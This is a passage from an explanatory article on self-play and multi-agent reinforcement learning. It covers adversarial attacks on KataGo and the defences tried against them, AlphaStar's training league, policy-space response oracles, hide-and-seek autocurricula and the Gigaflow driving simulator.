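Training against past copies does not necessarily solve the problem, since Gleave and colleagues' robots had done so and still lost. But Wang and colleagues found that different versions of KataGo had somewhat different weaknesses. The final attacker worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. This gave KataGo experience that its self-play had not produced on its own. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 simulations per move.

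In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. They trained at least one new attacker against each. The last column compares the computation used to train each attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train its victim.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
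|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
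| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. More search weakened the gift attack considerably, but the ring attack still worked even with a lot of search.

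The nine-round defence is the closest of these experiments to training with other agents. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved victim. The victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it practised with, but it did not learn a general defence. The separately trained attacker beat it with yet another version of the ring, although that attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the victim used 4,096 simulations. The training also made the victim weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of their games at equal search.

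These rings can differ in size, in number of eyes and in the position inside and outside them, though to a person they all look much the same and the remedy is nearly always to capture the stones inside. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer points out that an attacker has little incentive to find more variants once it has one that works. Nine attackers may therefore have given the victim only a narrow sample of the variants it needed to learn.

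The transformer defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play until it was roughly as strong as top human players, but it was still vulnerable to the ring. Even the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations. The 467% in the table is high because the transformer had relatively little training. Most of the attacker's computation went into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting the attacker to the transformer took less computation than training the transformer.

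Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely remaining cause. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found the same weakness in a network that had learned from a million human games. In games started from 24 positions with a ring already on the board, the original attacker beat their convolutional network 70% of the time and a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers 24% of the time, so network design seems to affect how often the attack works. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, a test that Tseng and colleagues' defences failed.

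The human-game result suggests that the underlying problem is a lack of instructive examples, which can occur in both human games and self-play. Self-play makes this lack harder to correct because the program's own misjudgement influences which examples it generates.

### The position in 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong, mainly because people added more examples by hand. He still considers the research problem unsolved. There are too many combinations of groups, eyes and empty points to cover, so the network will still misevaluate some rings.

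KataGo now also has transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a note from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger and less likely to misread complicated fights. There appears to be no published test of these networks against a newly trained ring attacker, and Tseng and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that they are safe.

KataGo is still stronger than people in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that when Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played it in 2026, he received a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the match roughly even. He won 2–1. Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

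### Was it a fair test?

KataGo could not respond to the attacker, which is one objection to the test. Its policy stayed frozen while the attacker trained for more than 2,000 GPU-days, and almost any fixed policy has some weakness. But under the minimax guarantee, an equilibrium policy would not be expected to lose more than half its games, with colours split evenly, however long the attacker trained. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the attacker's 97.3% win rate puts KataGo's exploitability, averaged over both colours, at about 0.95 or more out of a maximum of 1 when it uses 4,096 simulations.

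The assumption that the victim's policy is frozen is also realistic. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

Freezing a program does make it easier to attack. A frozen KataGo can lose in the same way indefinitely, while a person who had lost one large ring would probably watch for the next. Whenever a victim could train against a known attacker, that attacker soon stopped winning. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. A program that kept learning during use might therefore be much harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying this.

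The attacker loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in an ordinary game. This is the other objection to the result, but it means the attacker's wins must come from a specific flaw in KataGo. A win by a stronger all-round player would have shown only that KataGo could still improve. The results also form a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade in games like Go as players became stronger, and KataGo's results against strong, conventional opponents did not reveal this one.

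## StarCraft and the training league

A learner can go round a cycle like KataGo's indefinitely while always beating its previous version. The usual remedy is to train against a varied set of opponents. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It trained in a league, a population of stored policies in which some members are trained to exploit others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, and experimentally compares the effects of self-play, other opponents and recorded human games.

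### Why beating the latest version is not enough

Suppose $\phi(v,w)$ is the amount by which policy $v$'s chance of beating policy $w$ exceeds one half. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every policy has a rating $f$ and

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

In such a game, a policy that beats the latest version also beats every policy that version beats, so self-play makes steady progress. Chess ratings rest on a similar assumption, except that the chance of winning levels off when one player is much stronger. In that case, a fixed opponent stops being useful once the learner wins nearly every game, while a copy of the learner remains a close match.

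In a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each policy's wins and losses against all the others cancel out. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. For example, imagine three StarCraft policies. A wins 90% of its games against B, B wins 90% against C, and C wins 60% against A. With one half subtracted from each win rate, the results split up like this:

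$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4&-0.1\\-0.4&0&0.4\\0.1&-0.4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1&0.2\\-0.1&0&0.1\\-0.2&-0.1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0.3&-0.3\\-0.3&0&0.3\\0.3&-0.3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row on the left gives one policy's results against A, B and C. The row averages, 0.1, 0 and −0.1, are the ratings that produce the transitive part. The remainder is a rock-paper-scissors cycle large enough to reverse the result between A and C, so A loses to C despite having the highest average when C has the lowest.

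With only these policies available, self-play starting at C moves to B, then A, then back to C. If the cyclic entries were 0.1 instead of 0.3, A would beat C in 60% of games and self-play would stop at A. Cycles therefore matter when they are large compared with the differences in overall strength.

A network that cycles through strategies also forgets. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2022), Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues describe this as learning to beat new policies while needlessly getting worse against familiar ones. Training against a population makes it harder to keep cycling. If the learner has to beat strategies A, B and C at the same time, none of the three is enough, so it has to find a new one.

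### The spinning top

The number of opponents a learner needs depends on how many policies of similar strength counter one another. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the variety of policies at each level. Very few policies lose to everything and few are close to perfect, but many in between beat one another in cycles.

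On this view, a learner needs the most opponents at middle skill levels and fewer near the top. A program that starts at a higher level can skip that middle stage. Czarnecki and colleagues list search and imitation of people among the ways to start higher, and AlphaZero's use of search may be why it could train against only its latest copy.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that enormous cycles exist. Their proof uses players that encode their identities in their opening moves, look up in a table which of them is supposed to win, and then play to produce that result. If each player can send $n$ bits before the result is settled, there can be $2^n$ such players, with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 players. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies, and a ten-minute game of StarCraft allows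 at least 36,000 bits. But these players lose on purpose whenever the table requires it, and no sensible training method would aim for them, so the proof doesn't show that training will run into long cycles.

The evidence for the shape comes from nine real games. For most of these, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by varying how far a search program looked ahead and the random numbers it used. They included some players that tried to lose. The results had the expected shape, widest in the middle. In simulated training, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but nearly all populations above some critical size reached the strongest players. No population was large enough in an artificial game that was purely cyclic, while a single opponent was enough in a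 purely transitive one.

Part of this result was built in, because varying search depth produces players on a scale of strength. The KataGo attack also shows a limit of the spinning-top picture, because the attacker would be far below KataGo on the spinning top and still wins. This doesn't contradict the formal version of the theory, which compares whole groups of policies and allows a weak member of one group to beat a strong member of another. But it means that a narrow top gives no protection against an opponent designed to exploit one particular policy.

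### OpenAI Five keeps its old versions

The simplest way to add opponents is to keep past copies. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the system played 80% of its training games against its latest copy and 20% against past versions. Among past versions, it was more likely to play those it could still learn from.

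OpenAI Five's early play shows why opponents with a different style matter. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the system at first favoured large group fights over gathering resources, and fell far behind if the other team avoided fighting. Later it still used group fights when it had a large advantage, but gathered resources when it was behind.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against it to find out whether unusual tactics could beat it consistently. Vinyals and colleagues report that it defeated 99.4% of online players. OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins, and the game used simplified rules and only some of the usual characters. Czarnecki and colleagues also note that people found ways to exploit the system.

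Past copies can stop a learner from forgetting an answer, but they share its blind spots.

### Adding one best response at a time

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured how much agents come to depend on the agents they train with. Two agents learned at the same time in a laser-tag game, where players move around a maze and score a point by hitting the other player twice with a beam of light. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired agents from separate runs.

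On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored a combined 30.4 points per game, while agents from separate runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, where players could see less of the game, the combined score fell from 20.2 to 5.7, a loss of 71.7%. In two other games, which involved collecting apples and walking to a destination, the losses were only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because the agents had little need to react to each other.

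These are combined scores, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean worse play, because an unfamiliar opponent may have been harder to hit. But the runs differed only in their random seeds, so the size of the change shows how closely each agent had adapted to its training partner.

Lanctot and colleagues' remedy is a procedure called policy-space response oracles. An "oracle" here is any training method that returns an approximate best response. The procedure works as follows:

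1. Store one starting policy for each player.
2. Play the stored policies against one another and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to calculate a mixture of stored policies for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose a policy instead of a move.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture.
5. Store the new policies and return to step 2.

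In rock-paper-scissors, if the only stored policy is rock, the oracle returns paper. In the table for rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the oracle next returns scissors. Self-play against only the latest policy would then return to rock. In the table for all three policies, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, which no reply can beat on average.

Different mixtures in step 3 produce different known methods. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the endless cycle of best responses, and weighting all the policies equally gives fictitious play.

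For laser tag, Lanctot and colleagues used a faster version that trains a fixed number of policies in parallel. With ten levels of policies, the loss from pairing policies from separate runs fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest. On the largest map, the loss was 15.6% with five levels and 24.6% with three.

In a small poker game, the method's policies won more against a set of fixed opponents than those from a neural version of fictitious play, but they ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their method lost some precision in exchange for being able to adapt to different styles of play.

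The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Each new policy may have to relearn basic skills, and with $K$ policies for each of $n$ players the table has $K^n$ entries. Researchers are still trying to make the procedure more efficient, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

Some of its advantage comes from keeping old policies. Balduzzi and colleagues tested three versions on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and try to win the most areas. With the same training budget, all three beat the final policy from self-play. But the best mixture of all the policies that self-play had produced slightly outperformed two of the three. In another game, the self-play mixture still came last, though by a smaller margin than the final policy alone.

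### What AlphaStar took from human games

StarCraft players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. They see only what their own units see. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts around ten minutes.

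Self-play has trouble finding new strategies in a game like StarCraft. Suppose a policy has learned to fight well with ground units. To switch to aircraft, it would have to carry out a long and precise series of actions to build them, then lose many games while it learned to fly them. Because of these early losses, training would discourage aircraft before the policy had learned to use them. The policy's opponents are copies of itself, so they would be unlikely to learn to use aircraft either.

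DeepMind trained the first version of AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Even without reinforcement learning, this version was rated above 84% of human players. Later training used the human games in three ways. Every agent started from the imitation policy, and every agent was penalized for moving too far from it. The main agents were also sometimes rewarded for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) from a human game.

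Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. In the ratings below, a program that never acts scores 0 and StarCraft's built-in "elite" opponent scores 603.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitating policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
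| The same, with rewards for human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human games, AlphaStar did worse than the game's "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the score from imitation, and including the penalty added another 380. The human games therefore gave the agents a head start and also kept them using a wide range of strategies that they might otherwise have abandoned.

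### The league and its exploiters

AlphaStar's league had twelve learning agents of three kinds. At intervals, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues describe how the three kinds differed:

| Kind | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitating policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% past players of every kind, 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
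| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, with past versions as easier practice | After each copy joins the league |
| League exploiters | 6 | Past players of every kind | 25% of the time when a copy joins |

The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to use. A main exploiter only had to beat the current main agents, so it could rely on a trick that a different opponent would easily defeat. The main agents then met that trick in training and had a reason to learn to counter it. League exploiters looked for strategies that worked against the whole league. Resetting the exploiters encouraged them to find a different weakness instead of refining the strategy they already had.

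Researchers later tried a similar process with KataGo, in nine rounds of attack and defence. But AlphaStar's exploiters and main agents trained at the same time, with many weaknesses in the pool at once.

With hundreds of stored players, the choice of opponent becomes important. Fictitious play would give them all equal weight, which wastes most games on opponents that the learner already beats. AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play, in which agent $A$ meets stored player $B$ with probability

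$$P(B)=\frac{f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A\text{ beats }C])}.$$

The sum runs over every player $C$ that $A$ might meet. For main agents, the usual choice was $f(x)=(1-x)^p$, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so when $p$ is larger. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used $f(x)=x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about the same strength. With three possible opponents and $p=2$, the choices would be as follows:

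| Chance of beating this opponent | Share of games, hardest first | Share of games, even matches first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

The effect is larger in a full league. Suppose a main agent beats each of 899 players 95% of the time, but wins only 10% of its games against one exploiter. If it chose opponents at random, it would meet the exploiter in about one game in 900, too rarely to learn much. Under the rule that favours hard opponents, again with $p=2$, it would meet the exploiter in about 26% of its games.

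### What each part contributed

In the smaller experiment, main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A 284-point lead corresponds to winning about 84% of games. But nine of the twelve learning agents in the full league were exploiters, which were there to improve the other three. Human games had a much larger effect, nearly 1,400 points.

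The researchers compared ways of choosing opponents in training without exploiters. To measure forgetting, they recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, with priority for difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
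| Current agents only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current agents, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play against current agents alone produced nearly all of the strength. Adding past versions raised the rating by only 21 points, but it raised the lowest win rate from 46% to 71%. Past versions were a poor substitute for current opponents, however, as the first two rows show.

During the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents improved against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies. The equilibrium mixture of all players in the league consisted mostly of recent ones, which suggests that the league was progressing rather than cycling through the same strategies.

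The exploiters' decline may mean that the main agents had fewer weaknesses, or that the remaining ones were harder to find in the limited time before an exploiter restarted. KataGo's attacker, for example, could beat the full program only after long practice against weaker versions.

### Results against people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against players who had agreed to take part. The agent saw the game through a camera view and was limited to 22 actions in any five seconds, to keep superhuman speed from changing the contest. In 30 final games with each race, it won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Its rating with each race was in Grandmaster, the highest division.

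These opponents were new to AlphaStar, so the league had produced policies that generalised beyond its own members. The test gave weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because players did not know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the results do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation under repeated play. OpenAI's public test had at least allowed people to look for weaknesses in a known opponent.

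Blizzard, the game's publisher, changed the map selection shortly before the test. Instead of retraining, DeepMind used the four maps that remained from the old selection.

### Alpha-Kitten: more games against outsiders

AlphaStar's experiments do not show what adding more outside players to the league would have done. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested this on a much smaller scale with a two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens. The deck contains one Exploding Kitten, and a player who draws it without a Defuse card loses. Neither player can see the other's hand.

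Two training recipes started with agents that had copied the same six teachers. Each agent then played 1.25 million games against 30 fixed outside opponents and a growing number of its own past copies. The recipes differed only in whether at least 40% of the opponents chosen had to be fixed outsiders. Ananda Kumar calls this league self-play, although no member had the specific task of exploiting another.

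The 20 strongest agents from all the recipes in the study played a tournament, then faced two open-weight language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the agents, in text form.

| | No floor | 40% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents among the top 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Language models' score against them | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Agents' score against random play | 89.7% | 93.9% |
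| Agents' score against a rule-based program | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Average place among the top 20 | 14.0 | 17.7 |

The floor halved the language models' score but made the agents worse against other trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that practice against copies teaches an agent to beat strong players that resemble it, while practice against outsiders prepares it for unfamiliar play. The study did not try several floors or otherwise test this explanation.

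The comparison is also weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. Ananda Kumar used one random seed per recipe, so the three agents with the floor are all saved versions from one training run, and the five without it are all from another. Another pair of runs might give a different result. The agents with the floor still met outsiders 58–60% of the time at the end of training, but there is no record of how often the agents without it did, so the difference in practice is unknown.

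Another problem is that the outside opponents were weak. Qwen won exactly half its games against random play. The random player and the rule-based program were also in the pool of fixed opponents, so only the language models were new to the agents. With the floor, the agents may have learned to punish poor play without becoming more robust against strong, unfamiliar opponents.

Strength against outsiders also doesn't have to come at the expense of strength within the league. The tournament winner, which came from a third recipe without a floor, beat all 19 of its opponents and won 92.2% of its games against the language models. The agents with the floor won 92.5–92.8% of theirs, a difference within the margin of error of about four points.

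Cycles were also common. Before the tournament, Ananda Kumar had 50 agents all play one another. Among the top 20 of these, 15% of the possible groups of three formed a cycle, in which each agent beat one of the others and lost to the other. If every match had been a coin toss, 25% would have. No single ranking can describe such results, and an agent's place in the later 20-agent tournament was almost unrelated to how well it did against the language models.

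### How different are the members?

A league extends self-play by keeping old strategies in memory and adding agents that are rewarded for finding flaws. By Hernandez and colleagues' definition, this goes beyond self-play, because the exploiters are separate learners and not copies of the main agent. AlphaStar's exploiters still resembled its main agents, since all of them used the same network design and learning algorithm and began by imitating the same human games. The exploiters also returned to that starting point repeatedly, so they were all likely to miss any weakness that was hard to reach from it.

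A mixture of algorithms doesn't necessarily provide useful variety. In Ananda Kumar's study, agents that began by copying five algorithms and a rule-based program had an average rank of 14, while agents that began by copying six versions of one algorithm had an average rank of 5.4. The two training methods also used different opponents, so what the agents copied may not explain the difference.

Balduzzi and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which counts variety only among policies that belong in the population's equilibrium mixture, so an opponent that plays unusually but loses to everyone adds nothing. KataGo's attacker, which loses to amateurs, would pass in a population of strong Go programs if it were the only member that could beat KataGo. However, the test applies only to policies that someone has already found. Czarnecki and colleagues' guarantee of progress requires a population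 that covers all the styles at a given level, and they know of no simple way to count those styles without searching the entire game.

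## Hide-and-seek and driving in simulated worlds

AlphaStar's league got its variety from hundreds of stored policies. In a rich enough world, learners might produce variety without a league, because each learner's new skill gives the others a new problem to solve. OpenAI tested this idea with a game of hide-and-seek. Apple later added variety by training one network to drive among many versions of itself with different priorities.

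### The autocurriculum hypothesis

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, start by imagining Go with one player, who places black stones on the usual board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns this into real Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

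The example illustrates what Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem". A learner in a fixed environment can only become as capable as the environment requires, so researchers have to keep building new environments by hand. They hypothesize that learners that compete or cooperate can supply new problems for each other, through an autocurriculum. Whenever one player changes strategy, the other has a new best response to learn.

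Other players also change how a learner explores. Normally it has to balance actions that already work against new ones that will probably fail. But if the other players keep changing, it can reach new situations by following its current best policy. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". It isn't always enough, as AlphaStar's agents played very badly when they trained without human games.

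Leibo and colleagues also accept that an autocurriculum can cycle through the same strategies, as happens in rock-paper-scissors. Skills accumulate only if each new challenge requires something that the earlier ones did not.

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that progress in AI increasingly depends on generating new data rather than absorbing existing data. For example, a program that had learned everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result. Reinforcement learning generates its own data, but in a small, unchanging world the policy settles into a routine and the data stop being new. Other agents can prevent this by changing the world as they learn.

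Much of their evidence comes from biology, where faster cheetahs select for faster prey and vice versa. They acknowledge that artificial agents have not yet kept accumulating innovations in the same way. They also expect arms races in two-player zero-sum games to stop producing new strategies, because the best players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in cycles, which is the narrow top of Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top.

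### Forts, ramps and box surfing

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which one to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The simulated space has randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

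A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns a reward. After that, each hider gets 1 point per step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents receive a penalty for going too far outside the play area, but no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

All the agents used the same network, although each acted only on its own observations. Their behaviour went through six stages:

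1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to move a ramp to the shelter and jump in.
4. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to "surf". They took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
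6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, but the agents were good at finding loopholes in the simulator. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not on the ground, so an agent could surf by gripping the box beneath it and moving the box along with itself.

The later strategies added new steps to earlier ones. To stop surfing, a hider had to lock the spare boxes, deal with the ramps and still build a shelter in time. Larger teams divided this work, and teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, in the preparation phase than a single hider did.

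This progress also depended on large-scale training and varied layouts. Reaching the fourth stage took 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames of simulated play, and training never converged when the network learned from smaller batches of 8,000 or 16,000 samples. When layouts varied less, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes simply ran about using boxes as shields. Competition kept producing new problems for a long time, but the boxes, ramps and simulator limited what those problems could be, and Baker and colleagues think this version of the game probably has no seventh stage.

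"Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula" also compares hide-and-seek with curiosity-driven training, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. Agents moved boxes a lot when novelty depended only on the boxes' positions. They moved them much less when it also depended on details such as rotation and speed, presumably because small, pointless movements then counted as new. Curiosity-driven training therefore required someone to decide which kinds of novelty mattered, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponents' behavior determined which uses of the boxes were worthwhile.

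### Transfer to other tasks

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game by giving them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls. They compared networks that had first played hide-and-seek with networks that had first received curiosity-driven training and networks that started from scratch.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result after hide-and-seek |
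|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind a wall and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than after curiosity-driven training |
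| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents carried over useful ways of representing objects and places, but that their building skills were too specific to the game to reuse. In further tests, the agents' memory improved with more hide-and-seek training, but their performance on the two building tasks did not correspond to their progress through the stages.

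The tests give only weak support to the idea that an autocurriculum produces general skills, because the gains were small and most of the comparisons used three training runs. Agents that had developed a long series of increasingly complex strategies did not reliably do better at a different task.

An earlier OpenAI project produced a more striking example of transfer. In 2017, OpenAI trained simulated humanoids to wrestle by pushing each other out of a ring. At first, they also earned rewards for standing and staying near the centre, but OpenAI gradually removed these until only winning and losing counted. *Competitive Self Play* reports that a wrestler could stay upright in simulated wind, which it had never experienced and could not observe directly, while humanoids trained to walk fell over immediately.

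OpenAI's announcement has no figures for the strength of the wind or the number of falls. The comparison also favoured the wrestlers, because only they had practised standing while something pushed them. A fairer test would have included walkers trained with random pushes. The result still shows that a skill learned against an opponent can be useful without one.

The same wrestlers could withstand an unfamiliar force but had trouble with unfamiliar opponents. OpenAI found that pairs who learned together adapted too closely to each other, so it added past versions and separately trained agents as opponents. Gleave and colleagues later used a kneeling attacker to show that the wrestlers were still not robust.

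Training against one fixed opponent can work much worse than self-play. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that had practised only against a standard opponent beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, but lost 14.3 to 0.7 to an agent trained with self-play. A third opponent, unfamiliar to both agents, would have made a fairer test, but the first agent had learned little that worked against other opponents.

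With XLand (2021), DeepMind tried to produce broader skills by varying the game. Agents trained on a huge number of games in computer-generated 3D worlds, playing some games alone and others with players whose goals might match or conflict with theirs. DeepMind then tested the agents on games held out from training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, and they scored in nearly all of them without further training. This was a more direct test of generalisation to new tasks than Baker and colleagues' experiment, because the agents could not first practise the new game. But the games, worlds and other players all varied at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the agents' ability came from interacting with other players.

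### One network, many road users

Driving is a useful test for self-play because a good driver has to cope with strangers. It is also a mixed-motive game, in which road users have different destinations but all want to avoid a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow without any recordings of people driving.

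Up to 150 road users share a map, and the same network controls all of them. They range from 0.8 to 7 metres in length, so the smallest take up about as much space as a pedestrian and the largest are the size of a big van. Each has to reach a destination, sometimes by way of other points. At the start of an episode, each also receives its own random weights for different parts of the reward. In outline, road user $i$ gets

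$$R_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, r_{ik},$$

where each $r_{ik}$ stands for something such as hitting another vehicle, running a red light or staying in lane, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is how much it matters to this road user. The network receives the weights as an input, so it can learn a different driving style for each set.

A driver earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint. Each driver has a collision weight between 0 and 3, and its penalty for a collision is that weight plus a tenth of its speed in metres per second. In a crash at 10 metres per second, a driver with a weight of 0 loses 1 point and a driver with a weight of 3 loses 4, so the first has much less reason to wait for a safe gap. Other weights produce drivers that run red lights, brake harshly or, in rare cases, drive against the traffic.

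Drivers observe the position, size and velocity of nearby vehicles, but not their destinations or reward weights. They can't assume that an approaching car will stop, because its driver's reward may put very little weight on stopping.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some drivers deliberately unreliable. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. The network learned only from the other drivers' experience. These faults are the closest Gigaflow comes to training with outside agents, since a person designed them and the learner would have had no reason to produce them.

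The full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one computer with eight GPUs. The researchers estimated that training cost less than $5 per million km, which would put the full run at under $8,000.

The agents drove better with more training. In one test, vehicles in several lanes had to merge into a single lane to get past an obstruction. After 100 million steps of experience, counting each road user separately, they drove out of their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided crashing, but only the cars on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million km, all the vehicles got through reliably. As in hide-and-seek, the agents improved without a planned series of lessons.

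### Results on outside benchmarks

The researchers tested one trained policy on three driving benchmarks, without further training, and compared it with programs designed or trained for each.

| Benchmark | Control of the other vehicles | Gigaflow | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Rules, with some staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Rules, following the centre of the lane | 93.8 | 92.2 |
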